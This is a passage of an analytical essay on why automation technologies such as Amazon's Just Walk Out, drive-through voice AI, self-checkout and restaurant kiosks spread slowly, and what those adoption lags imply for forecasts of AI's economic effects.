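Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance, for example with a payment card, and the system gives them a numeric code for that visit. Cameras and shelf sensors detect when a hand touches a product. As Amazon (2024) describes it, algorithms then identify the product and add it to that shopper's virtual basket. The system must also detect when a shopper puts something back. Matching products to shoppers this way is harder than reading a barcode, because two people may reach for the same shelf at once.

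Until mid-2024 Amazon's Just Walk Out system processed camera images, sensor readings and product data piece by piece, which was slow. C-Store Dive reports that a new model analysed them all together and produced receipts faster and more accurately. Amazon announced the model almost four months after news broke that it was removing the system from its American supermarkets.

### Who checked the receipts?

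The news site The Information was the first to report the removal, in April 2024. According to Retail Dive, it also reported that people in India monitored shopping. The most quoted figure from that month's coverage was that people had taken part in 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sessions in 2022, which made it sound as if the system secretly relied on remote cashiers.

Amazon denied that anyone watched live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that employees labelled recordings to train the algorithms, including "a significant portion" of early transactions in the large stores. He said they also checked a sample of sessions for accuracy and reviewed some in which the algorithm's confidence was low. He thought 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" but did not give another number.

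The 70% figure therefore doesn't mean that the system could handle only 30% of shoppers by itself. Labelling old recordings is part of developing the product, and a company can do less of it as the algorithms improve, whereas checking a receipt before charging the customer is a cost of that sale. Kumar said that people reviewed only a small share of receipts but refused to give the figure, which an outsider would need to judge how capable the system was.

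A cashierless system can need retraining when a store changes. Amazon was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh supermarkets at the time, and a spokesman told Del Rey that this would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out.

### Why supermarkets were harder

Large baskets make small error rates matter more. Suppose the system is unsure about 1% of items, independently of one another, and a person must review any basket that contains one. A customer with three items then has a 97% chance of needing no review:

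0.99^3 = 0.97

For a customer with 40 items the chance is only 67%:

0.99^40 = 0.67

If a checkout system is unsure about 1% of items in a three-item basket, it would have to be unsure about only one item in 1,300 to do as well with a 40-item basket. The 1% is hypothetical, but the same algorithm could clearly be good enough for a stadium snack bar and not for a weekly grocery trip.

The equipment also cost more in a large store. Kumar said the cost of Just Walk Out grows with the floor area it covers. Amazon replaced it with Dash Carts, shopping trolleys with a scanner and a screen, whose cost grows with the number of shoppers. Jon Jenkins, another Amazon executive, made the same point in Axios's *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024). A supermarket with 30 times the floor area of a snack bar and three times as many customers would spend about ten times as much per customer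 on cameras and sensors.

Amazon emphasised that customers on a big grocery trip like to see a running total and check that their coupons have worked, whereas Just Walk Out showed them neither until the receipt arrived. This explanation is plausible, but it is also the least embarrassing one for the company. In the same 2024 statement, Amazon said it was working on "faster and more reliable receipts" for large stores, which suggests that the existing ones were not good enough. The obstacle in supermarkets was therefore probably a mixture of capability and cost, and customers' wish for a running total made the system less worth fixing.

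### Stadiums and hospitals

Just Walk Out has done better in other companies' premises. It grew from about 140 of them in April 2024 to more than 360, across five countries, by January 2026, or about 70% a year. One of the newer sites is a shop at a technical college in Washington state, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026).

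Many of these places have short bursts of demand, when a queue costs the shop sales. Amazon reports that the first Just Walk Out shop at Lumen Field, a stadium in Seattle, had 85% more transactions per game and 112% more sales, though it presumably chose a flattering example. Delaware North, which runs more than a dozen such shops in stadiums, served 20 to 30% more customers in them than at its traditional stands. Lumen Field's decision to order more of these shops, going from two to nine, is more convincing than either company's figures.

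In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Fresh and Go stores. It had 57 Fresh stores and 15 Go stores, according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026). The American Fresh supermarkets had stopped using Just Walk Out almost two years earlier, so their closure is poor evidence about the system. The Go convenience stores are a better test, because they were small and Amazon had designed them around it. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding the two chains. That could refer to rents or prices as much as to cameras, but it points to a business problem rather than to errors in the receipts.

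### Voice ordering at the drive-through

McDonald's tested IBM's voice-ordering system in more than 100 American restaurants before ending the trial. In *Who's taking your fast-food order?*, Sataua (2026) recalls the viral videos of botched orders. The videos show that the system made mistakes but not how often, and employees make mistakes too.

Other chains continued to use AI to take orders. Wendy's has used its FreshAI system since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Taco Bell had voice AI at just over 100 restaurants in July 2024, according to Morris (2024), in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*. Two years later, more than 890 had it, according to Revell (2026), in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million orders a month with AI and plans to have the system at more than 360 drive-throughs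 by the end of March 2027. Its employees have had to intervene half as often since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026).

McDonald's began testing an AI drive-thru system in June 2026. It takes orders in English and Spanish, and the company says it is more than 90% accurate. It is part of ArchIQ, a larger package that also tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window. The American rollout is due to start in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

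Only 6% of American restaurants used AI for customer orders in early 2026, according to a National Restaurant Association report covered by Restaurant Dive. Many restaurants have no drive-through, so the share among those that could use the technology must be higher.

### How accurate is it?

The best independent figures come from Intouch Insight, a company that sends people to pose as restaurant customers. Its shoppers visited restaurants with voice AI 120 times for the *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and another 120 times for the *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). The main study covers 13 chains and provides a comparison.

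| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on which AI took at least part of the order | 93% | 77% |
| Share of those orders that AI finished alone | 77% | 84% |
| Correct orders at restaurants with voice AI | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Correct orders in the main study | 87% | 89.3% |
| Customers at AI restaurants who had to repeat themselves | 34% | nearly 30% |

By mid-2026, restaurants with voice AI were filling orders about as accurately as restaurants in general. But the samples are small. The rise in accuracy falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, and the rise in the share of orders that AI finished alone could easily be due to chance. The 90.8% accuracy figure also appears to cover all 120 visits, including 28 on which AI took no part of the order. This makes little difference if employees were as accurate on those 28 as in the main study, because accuracy on the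 other 92 would then be about 91%.

Intouch Insight had chosen restaurants reported to use voice AI, but an employee took the whole order on almost a quarter of visits. A count of restaurants with the system therefore overstates how much of the order-taking it does.

Judging AI only by how often employees take over can also make it look better than it is. In 2025 AI took the whole order on 72% of visits, but only 81% of those orders were correct. So customers got the right food without an employee helping to take the order on 58% of visits (0.72 × 0.81). The kitchen probably made some of the errors. When an employee took over, 95% of orders were correct, but that figure is based on only about 25 visits.

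Most of the AI's difficulties were with unusual requests. Changes to a standard item accounted for 62% of incorrect AI orders in 2025. In 2026, a shopper who asked for chilli instead of fries with a meal received and paid for both.

A 2026 report by the trade magazine QSR, cited by PYMNTS, gives a much lower figure. It found that AI completed 40% of orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without an employee's intervention, double the previous year's rate. Intouch Insight visited the same three chains and reported figures so much higher that the two sources must define intervention differently. QSR may, for example, count an employee who corrects the order at the window. Two systems' intervention rates are comparable only if they count the same things.

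### Most orders are not enough

A system that works on most orders can still cost more than an employee. Let w be the cost of the employee's time per order and m the cost of the AI. A share q of orders needs an employee's help, at a cost of h each. The AI also gets an additional share e of orders wrong, compared with an employee, and each error costs l. The AI is cheaper if

m + qh + el < w

Suppose the employee's time costs 50 cents per order and the AI costs 15 cents. Each rescue costs $1, because the employee has to stop other work and find out what the customer has already said, and each error costs $5 in refunds and wasted food. These prices are invented, but Intouch Insight's results supply the rates. In 2025 q was about 0.23 and e about 0.04, so the AI cost

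$0.15 + 0.23 × $1 + 0.04 × $5 = $0.58

per order, or 8 cents more than the employee. In 2026 q was about 0.16 and e about zero, so it cost 31 cents and saved 19. In a demonstration, a system that finishes 77% of orders would look much like one that finishes 84%.

The restaurant also saves the 19 cents only if it can use the employee's time for something else. At 40 orders an hour, a system that needs help with 16% of them interrupts somebody about every nine minutes, so an employee has to keep the headset on. If it needed help with only 1%, the interruptions would come every two and a half hours, and a manager could deal with them. Most of the reduction in staff may therefore come from the last few percentage points of reliability. Taco Bell says employees at its AI-equipped restaurants are quitting less, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026).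 If so, the AI has made their job easier, but that doesn't show that restaurants need fewer of them.

A company can reduce the cost of the remaining orders by pooling the people who handle them. If 100 restaurants each need help six or seven times an hour for 30 seconds, five or six people working continuously could handle all the requests from one office. In practice it might take ten, because requests would sometimes arrive together. Remote help lets a company install a system before it is fully reliable, but it also makes the system look more capable than it is, because customers don't see the workers and might think the restaurants are fully automated.

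### Slow diffusion or missing capability?

The deployment lag begins when a machine can do the task reliably. If IBM's system could not take orders well enough in 2024, the end of the trial does not show that restaurants are slow to adopt working technology. Measuring the lag from the first impressive demonstration would mistake years of unfinished engineering for resistance by managers and customers.

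McDonald's next attempt suggests that capability was the main obstacle. The company returned to the same task two years later with a different system and announced a national rollout within four months of first testing it. Its menu and customers had changed little in the meantime. The new system may also be cheaper, so cost could have played a part.

Forecasters should decide what counts as good enough before looking at adoption. If they judge a machine's readiness by whether it succeeded or was withdrawn, then capable machines always spread quickly by definition. A reasonable standard for the drive-through is that a system matches employees' accuracy and rarely needs their help. By Intouch Insight's figures, voice AI roughly matched employees' accuracy by mid-2026 but still needed their help too often. Most of the delay so far is therefore development time, and it is too early to say how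 long restaurants will take to adopt a system that meets both requirements.

At least one large chain, Chick-fil-A, does not plan to adopt AI order-taking. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says that it will keep people taking drive-through orders because hospitality is part of what it sells. Its drive-throughs were the slowest of the 13 chains in the 2026 study, at just over seven minutes a visit, but 98% of the shoppers were satisfied.

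## What the cases share and where they differ

Telephone subscribers had to start dialling when AT&T converted their exchange, but most customers of banks, supermarkets and restaurants could still go to an employee after the machines arrived. This choice accounts for much of the contrast in the table. Operators in a converted city lost work at once, whereas in the other cases jobs changed slowly or by too little to measure.

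| Technology | Working version | Wide adoption | Main obstacle | Who bore the cost of change | Effect on jobs | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching | About 1917 for large cities | 60% of AT&T telephones by 1940 | Changes to the rest of the system, then high fixed costs in small towns | AT&T, its operators, and callers who had to learn to dial | Young operators down 50–80% in converted cities | None |
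| Cash machines | Early 1970s | About 2000 | Too little income from machines outside branches | Banks, then users through surcharges | Teller numbers steady until 2010, but probably lower than without machines | None |
| Self-checkout | 1986 trial | Most grocery companies by 2008 | Small savings after theft and supervision | Retailers, shoppers and the remaining cashiers | Small or no measured cuts; some leavers not replaced | Removals and limits by some chains; local laws |
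| McDonald's kiosks | Trials by the early 2000s | 72% of American restaurants by 2019 | Probably the wait for a chain-wide remodelling | McDonald's, franchisees and customers | Not measured at McDonald's | None |
| Just Walk Out | In use in small shops; unproven in supermarkets | Not yet | Capability and cost in large stores | Amazon and other shop owners | Not measured | Amazon removed it from its American supermarkets in 2024 |
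| Drive-through voice AI | Near employees' accuracy by 2026, but still needs help | Not yet | Capability | Restaurant chains and employees who rescue orders | Not measured | McDonald's ended one trial in 2024 and began another in 2026 |

A company can undo automation most easily while the old system is still in place. A supermarket that turns off its self-checkout machines still has staffed tills, but a telephone company that had scrapped its switchboards would have had to buy and staff them again. Self-checkout was cheap to add and is cheap to remove because the rest of the store works without it.

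The companies paid for the equipment, but they could shift some of the work or expense to customers. Shoppers scan their own groceries, and many ATM owners charge other banks' customers a fee.

### Two fitted curves

McDonald's kiosks and supermarket self-checkout both have figures from the fast part of their growth. The share of American McDonald's restaurants with kiosks rose from 20% in 2017 to 72% in 2019. The logistic growth rate is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the odds:

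r = [ln(0.72/0.28) - ln(0.20/0.80)]/2 = 1.17

At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 3.8 years. Self-checkout went from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, so r is 0.57 and the same increase takes 7.8 years.

The kiosk curve is inaccurate for the years it was not fitted to. It gives 45% for 2018, when the true figure was 53%, and 89% for 2020, when the pandemic had stopped growth at 73%. A logistic curve is also a doubtful choice for a single company working to a schedule. PYMNTS reported that McDonald's planned to add kiosks at 1,000 American restaurants a quarter for eight or nine quarters, which would produce linear growth.

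Surveys by the food industry group FMI cover a longer period and can be used to check the self-checkout adoption curve. They count food retailers that have the machines in at least one store.

| Year | Fitted curve | FMI surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 6% | 6% or 14% |
| 2002 | 26% | 17.5% or 19% |
| 2003 | 38% | nearly 30% |
| 2005 | 66% | 45.6% |
| 2008 | 91% | 62.8% |

By 2008 the curve was almost 30 percentage points too high, partly because of its starting values. The 6%, described earlier as a share of supermarkets, seems to be a share of companies. Supermarket News reported that 6% of chains with at least 11 stores used self-checkout in one or more of them. Another FMI study for the same year, also reported by Supermarket News, put that share at 14%. If the curve starts from 14% and keeps the 38%, the climb takes 13 years instead of 7.8. The 38% may also be too high, since FMI's *Self-Checkout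 Grows Rapidly, Use of Biometric and Wireless Systems Jumps* (2003) reported that nearly 30% of food retailers were "experimenting" with the machines.

A logistic curve through 6% in 1999 and the 62.8% reported in Chain Store Age's *A New Tipping Point* (2008) has a growth rate of 0.36 per year and takes 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The actual rise took somewhere between 8 and 21 years, since retailers passed 10% around 2000 and 90% at some point between 2008 and 2021.

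People at the time made the same mistake with more confidence. Kiosk Marketplace's *More groceries check out self-service* (2004) reported that the market analyst Greg Buzek counted about 34,000 self-checkout machines in use and predicted 244,000 by 2007, with almost every chain using them. His forecast required growth of 64% a year. In 2008 more than a third of companies still had no machines, and in 2013 there were only about 191,000 worldwide.

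### Before take-off and after installation

Self-checkout took 13 years to go from Kroger's first trial to 6% of large chains. Steady growth from a single store is enough to explain this slow start. The United States has roughly 32,000 supermarkets, and at a growth rate of 0.57 a year, a technology takes about 13 years to spread from one of them to 6%. The match is partly luck, because the observed 6% counts chains rather than stores and the growth rate is probably too high. But the calculation shows that a technology can grow steadily for a decade and still be in so few stores that it looks like a failure.

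McDonald's kiosks spread differently. Convenience Store News' *Self-Checkout Systems on the Rise* reported that McDonald's and Jack in the Box were already testing kiosks in the early 2000s, and that executives said the kiosks shortened queues. At the 2017–2019 growth rate, kiosks would have spread from one McDonald's restaurant to 20% of the chain in about seven years. They took about twice that long, so for much of that time McDonald's had probably not yet decided to roll them out.

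Once McDonald's had decided to install kiosks, it could move much faster than a whole industry. In Yoon's survey of Korean restaurants, the share with a kiosk rose from 1.7% in 2018 to 5.5% in 2021, a logistic growth rate of 0.40 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% would take 11 years, about three times as long as at McDonald's. The estimate is rough because it uses only the earliest part of the curve, but a slower pace would make sense, since the Korean figure combines the decisions of thousands of separate owners, many with small restaurants. Large groups also moved first in American supermarkets. In the *2007 Supermarket Panel Report* by Chung, Kinsey and colleagues, which describes a panel of 270 stores, self-scanning more than doubled in stores belonging to groups of more than 50 stores, while most other services hardly changed.

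Installation also ran ahead of use, and at one point the two may have moved in opposite directions. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that self-checkout's share of transactions in supermarkets that had it fell from 22% to 16% in the three years to 2010, although more companies had been installing it. Chain Store Age gives 25% for 2008, so the level is uncertain. The share had risen to the 30% mentioned earlier by 2021 and stayed there in 2022, according to Baker (2024), a vice president of FMI. It was about one-third in 2025, according to Markenson (2026) in *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report*. Knowledge at Wharton cites a much higher estimate of 55% for 2022, but FMI's figures are more consistent from year to year.

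Withdrawals of self-checkout by individual chains have been a poor guide to the industry. Chains were removing machines long before the cutbacks of 2023. In 2005 Walmart took self-checkout out of a four-month-old store in Jane, Missouri, because older shoppers had rejected it. In 2011 the supermarket company Albertsons LLC finished removing all of its machines, and the chain Big Y decided to do the same, saying they could not provide good enough service, according to Supermarket News. Yet self-checkout's share of transactions roughly doubled over the next ten years, and Fortune reported that even in late 2023 Walmart was adding more machines than it removed.

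### Ranking the obstacles

Small financial gains are the best-supported cause of delay, followed in order by organisational complementarities, law, network effects, customers' reluctance and labour opposition. An obstacle with weaker evidence could still have been decisive in a particular place. The list excludes immature equipment because the deployment lag starts only when a machine works.

The evidence on small gains is consistent across several industries. AT&T converted its largest exchanges first, large banks were early buyers of cash machines, and early barcode scanners took more than eight years to pay for themselves. The surcharge on cash machines is the most convincing case because growth sped up when owners' income changed, while the machines' basic function stayed the same.

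Sellers and consultants made self-checkout sound more profitable than it probably was. In 2005 Supermarket News reported a price of $20,000 to $23,000 per machine and a payback time of 12 to 15 months. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers* expected a store to save 80 to 120 hours of labour a week. At $12 an hour, that is $960 to $1,440 a week, enough to pay for four machines in 13 to 22 months. But by Beck's rule of thumb, the hypothetical store described earlier would lose an extra $1,875 of stock a week, which is more than the labour saving.

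Such sums matter because grocers' profit margins are thin. Food retailers kept 2.1% of sales as profit in 2025, according to Markenson, so an extra loss of 0.25% of sales would cut profit by about an eighth. Saving the same amount in wages would raise profit by about an eighth. Thin margins can therefore encourage or discourage automation, because they make retailers sensitive to small changes in wages or theft. This helps explain why chains have both installed and removed the same machines.

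AT&T's archives document its organisational changes in detail, and barcode scanners and McDonald's kiosks also depended on other changes. Nobody has measured how many years these changes added to adoption, which weakens the evidence. Companies may also put off reorganising because the gain is small, so the first two obstacles overlap.

Laws had the clearest effects, but in few places. Oregon's ban delayed self-service petrol for decades, and most of the Long Beach stores in the city's survey closed their self-checkout machines. Laws on bank branching, by contrast, mostly changed where banks put cash machines and who owned them.

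Network effects have good statistical support, but only for cash machines and barcodes. A kiosk in one restaurant becomes hardly more useful when other restaurants install them.

Customers' reluctance seems to affect how much the machines are used more than whether they are installed, and it can be hard to tell from dislike of a bad machine. Buzek said his wife had once refused to shop anywhere without self-checkout. Two years later she avoided it unless the queues were long, because employees had to step in so often. Better machines might have changed her mind, but the older shoppers in Jane may just have preferred a cashier.

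Little evidence suggests that labour opposition directly delayed any of these machines. Cities with unionised operators were slightly more likely to get automatic switching, and the contract at Andrews's supermarkets protected cashiers from dismissal but did not keep the machines out. Unions had more effect when they persuaded governments to legislate, as in Long Beach and Rhode Island.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

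Broader data can show whether these cases were unusually slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in up to 166 countries. It estimates adoption lags, meaning the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. These lags leave out the technology's later spread within the country, which is most of what happened in the cases above.

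They inferred the date of arrival from the shape of each country's data. A later study, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, writes the basic relationship as

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t - τ - D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The first two terms set the level and the long-run growth. The last term adds β₃/(t - τ - D) to the growth rate. If β₃ is 1, it adds 20 percentage points five years after arrival but 2 points after fifty years, so a series still rising steeply implies a recent arrival. This method dates the arrival of steam and motor merchant ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

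The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. Comin and Hobijn's published 2010 version gives an average of 45 years. Fink and colleagues found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. Their averages for individual technologies range from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet, with 51 for the telephone and 14 for the personal computer.

Adoption lags have become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, and that the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. The trend therefore began long before computers. The estimates of Fink and colleagues average about 55 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 17 years for later ones.

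The lag fell more slowly in rich countries, which are the most relevant comparison for the mainly American cases. Fink and colleagues' estimates imply that a technology invented a century later had a lag 50% shorter in rich countries and about 70% shorter in developing countries.

The shortest recent lags are less reliable evidence than the long trend. Fink and colleagues date fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks to 2009 and have data to 2023, so they could not measure a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that had not yet adopted 4G are missing. Older technologies have had time to reach late adopters. The 4G figures cover everyone living within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, and operators could build on networks they already had.

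The method also fails often. Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of their estimates because those estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Only 57% of Fink and colleagues' estimates were both plausible and precise.

A technology can arrive quickly and still be little used. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Martí Mestieri separate a country's adoption lag from its intensity of use, since a late start shifts the diffusion curve sideways and light use shifts it down. With a similar model, Fink and colleagues found that developing countries used technologies about 53% as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of a technology does not follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use. Self-checkout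 is an example, since its use appears to have dropped between 2007 and 2010.

In the American cases, later technologies also spread faster. The climb from 10% to 90% took about 38 years for dial telephones, 15 to 20 for cash machines, and 8 to 21 for self-checkout. But the cases are few and not independent, because self-checkout relied on scanners and barcodes that shops already had.

### What chosen cases cannot show

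Researchers study dial telephones, cash machines and self-checkout partly because these technologies spread slowly or caused disputes. Technologies that spread without trouble give historians less to explain. Mobile banking, for example, changed bank branches within about ten years, but people seldom cite it when they discuss slow adoption. An average adoption time calculated only from famous delays will therefore be too long.

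Leaving out failures has the opposite effect. Clarence Saunders, whose Piggly Wiggly shops had made self-service popular, developed an automated grocery called Keedoozle in 1937. It never spread, so it has no deployment lag to include in an average, and neither does the Bankograph. The cross-country data also leave out failures, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Such data can show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

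As with factory motors, the measured lag depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues give electric cars a lag of 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although manufacturers had sold electric cars around 1900. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count electricity's lag from the Niagara transmission line of 1896, which they treat as the first usable product. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after that line, but 22 years after Edison's Pearl Street power station of 1882. People can therefore choose a starting date that makes adoption look slower or faster, depending on what they want to show.

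Every technology in the comparison table also needed equipment at each site. Mobile banking mostly avoided that cost because customers used their own phones. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* likewise lists AI's ability to run on existing digital infrastructure as one reason for its fast adoption. The cases in the table can't show how long a technology takes to spread when adding a site costs almost nothing.

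## What the cases imply for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, or of when it will have a stated effect on the world. People who cite cash machines or self-checkout as a reason to expect slow change from AI usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Machines that let customers serve themselves worked for years or decades before most customers used them.
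2. The delays had general causes, such as small savings, the need to reorganise work, and the law.
3. The same causes apply to AI.
4. AI's economic effects will therefore come years or decades after the capabilities that make them possible.

Each of the first three statements could be false or only partly true. Even if all three are true, the conclusion is about economic effects and can't be used to predict when a new capability will arrive.

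### Two forecasts that people confuse

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the later date as a forecast of economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, the researchers expected a lag of 69 years, longer than the 61 years between AT&T's first adequate switch for large cities and the closure of its last manual exchange.

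The organisers had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both dates. The questions differed mainly in that one asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations. This wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap between the two dates, so the gap is poor evidence that AI researchers expect slow diffusion. The answers were also unstable, since the medians in a survey one year earlier had been 2060 and 2164.

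### How long and how general were the delays?

The earlier machines spread with lags that varied greatly in length. Dial telephones took about 38 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Kiosks at McDonald's, where one company planned for the whole chain, took less than four years at the fitted growth rate. Mobile banking changed bank branches within about a decade. A lag of years is therefore well supported, but a lag of decades mostly fits equipment that somebody had to buy and install at thousands of separate sites.

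Several causes of delay recurred across industries, but the same cause can produce a long delay in one case and a short one in another. Small savings held back the barcode scanner because a store had to pay for the whole system in advance. A firm that can try an AI system for a monthly fee also wants the savings to exceed the cost, but it can find out in weeks whether they do and cancel if they don't. Forecasting AI's lag therefore requires knowing how large each obstacle is for AI, as well as whether it exists.

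### How far AI has spread

By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

At work, 40% of American employees reported using AI in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, according to a Gallup survey cited by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate of

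[ln(0.40/0.60) - ln(0.20/0.80)]/2 = 0.49

a year, and takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. That is near the fast end of the range for self-checkout, although AI is spreading through every industry at once. Two points make a poor forecast, as the self-checkout figures showed, and nobody knows the ceiling for AI.

Firms reported much less AI use than employees did. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't installed any AI, which may explain part of the difference. The survey also counts a shop with five employees the same as a company with 50,000.

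In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts these two figures, which come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The figures are more than two years old, and the share of working hours has probably risen since.

People with access to a better system often don't use it. By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT had offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, for almost a year. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, less than 1% of free users and less than 7% of paying users used one on a given day. Use of reasoning rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason. Many users had apparently never changed the setting. OpenAI could remove that obstacle for everybody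 at once, whereas a bank had to persuade customers one at a time to try a cash machine.

Spending is a better guide to how heavily AI is used than the number of users, because heavy users usually pay more. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that companies' spending on generative AI tripled in a year to roughly $37 billion. This figure doesn't measure what customers gain, and some of the spending may be on experiments that produce nothing useful.

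### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a long lag

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*).

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Developers first improve what a model can do, and then build products around it. Next, people learn to use the products. Finally, organisations and laws change to suit them. A more capable model shortens the first stage but may do little to speed up the others. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although better computers have existed for decades and the drawbacks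 of failing to modernise are plain.

They also argue that AI tends to speed up work that was not causing most of the delay. Suppose an engineer spends two days drafting an application and a regulator takes 28 days to approve it. An AI that drafts the application instantly shortens the process from 30 days to 28. In competitive fields the gain may disappear. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute can write twice as many documents, each side has more to read and neither is better off.

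Their forecast does not depend on AI progress stopping, so a disappointing or impressive new model is not evidence for or against it. Similarly, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when computers became able to hold a convincing conversation, a milestone people had discussed for decades, "not much about the world changed".

Fast and intensive use of AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they dispute much of the evidence for it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they note that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They also point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, though many used it for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

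The same evidence also fits a less gradual future. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The S-curve supports this point, because both fast and slow technologies begin with a small share of users. The employee survey and the spending figures are more informative than the low starting levels because they show how quickly use is growing.

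### Oks's case for rebuilding the firm

Oks, who attributes the loss of teller jobs to the smartphone rather than the cash machine, expects modest gains from AI in the near term because most firms are fitting it into jobs designed for people. People in the AI industry often imagine a "drop-in remote worker", a system that joins a company and does an employee's job. Oks thinks a firm that tries this will meet constant friction, because its procedures rely on a person to handle whatever the job description leaves out. He expects the large gains, and the large job losses, to come from firms that organise their work around AI from the start.

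Electrification supports this argument, since factories gained most after their owners redesigned the buildings around electric motors. New firms can avoid some of that delay because they have no old procedures to replace, but they need time to grow. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. Many of those firms grew for reasons that had little to do with computers, so the figure measures the ordinary replacement of old firms by new ones. If AI's effects depended on the same process, they would take decades.

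Oks expects AI to have a slow start, but he thinks change could come suddenly later because AI will eventually be able to build the organisations that make the best use of it. Neither electric motors nor cash machines could do that. He differs from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly over whether AI can remove the obstacles to its own use.

### The case for fast diffusion

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds the same disagreement in the wider debate about jobs. People alarmed about job losses expect AI to keep improving and firms to adopt it fairly smoothly. Others expect errors and the work of managing change to slow firms down considerably.

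One argument for fast diffusion is that AI is software. Each new cash machine or kiosk cost money and needed a site, whereas a company can give thousands of employees access to a chatbot on computers they already have. Mobile banking is the closest precedent among the earlier cases.

Most people can also start using AI without training, by typing or speaking. Reluctance to use AI has faded quickly among at least one group of skilled workers. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, was paying software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it, to measure the difference in speed. A growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must have put some people off, but the lower pay does not explain why developers gave this reason.

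AI also improves after a customer has started using it. A supermarket that bought a self-checkout machine in 2003 had much the same machine several years later. Anthropic added web search to its Claude chatbot in March 2025, and customers didn't have to install anything. Appel and colleagues report that by August, the share of conversations that involved searching databases and other sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49%.

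Finally, AI might do some of the reorganising itself. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply a new technology, and that AI may now take over part of that role. There is some early evidence of this in software. Google had AI agents work with its developers on one complicated migration of old code, and completed it six times faster than it could have a year earlier. Moving old programs to new systems is one of the jobs that delay firms' use of AI.

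Citadel Securities, a trading firm quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), argues that even if AI can improve itself, people and institutions won't necessarily adopt it at an accelerating rate. This objection is sound where adoption depends on a regulator's approval or a customer's trust, but weaker where the delay comes from technical work, such as connecting databases, that AI can increasingly do.

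### When rapid progress is a reason to wait

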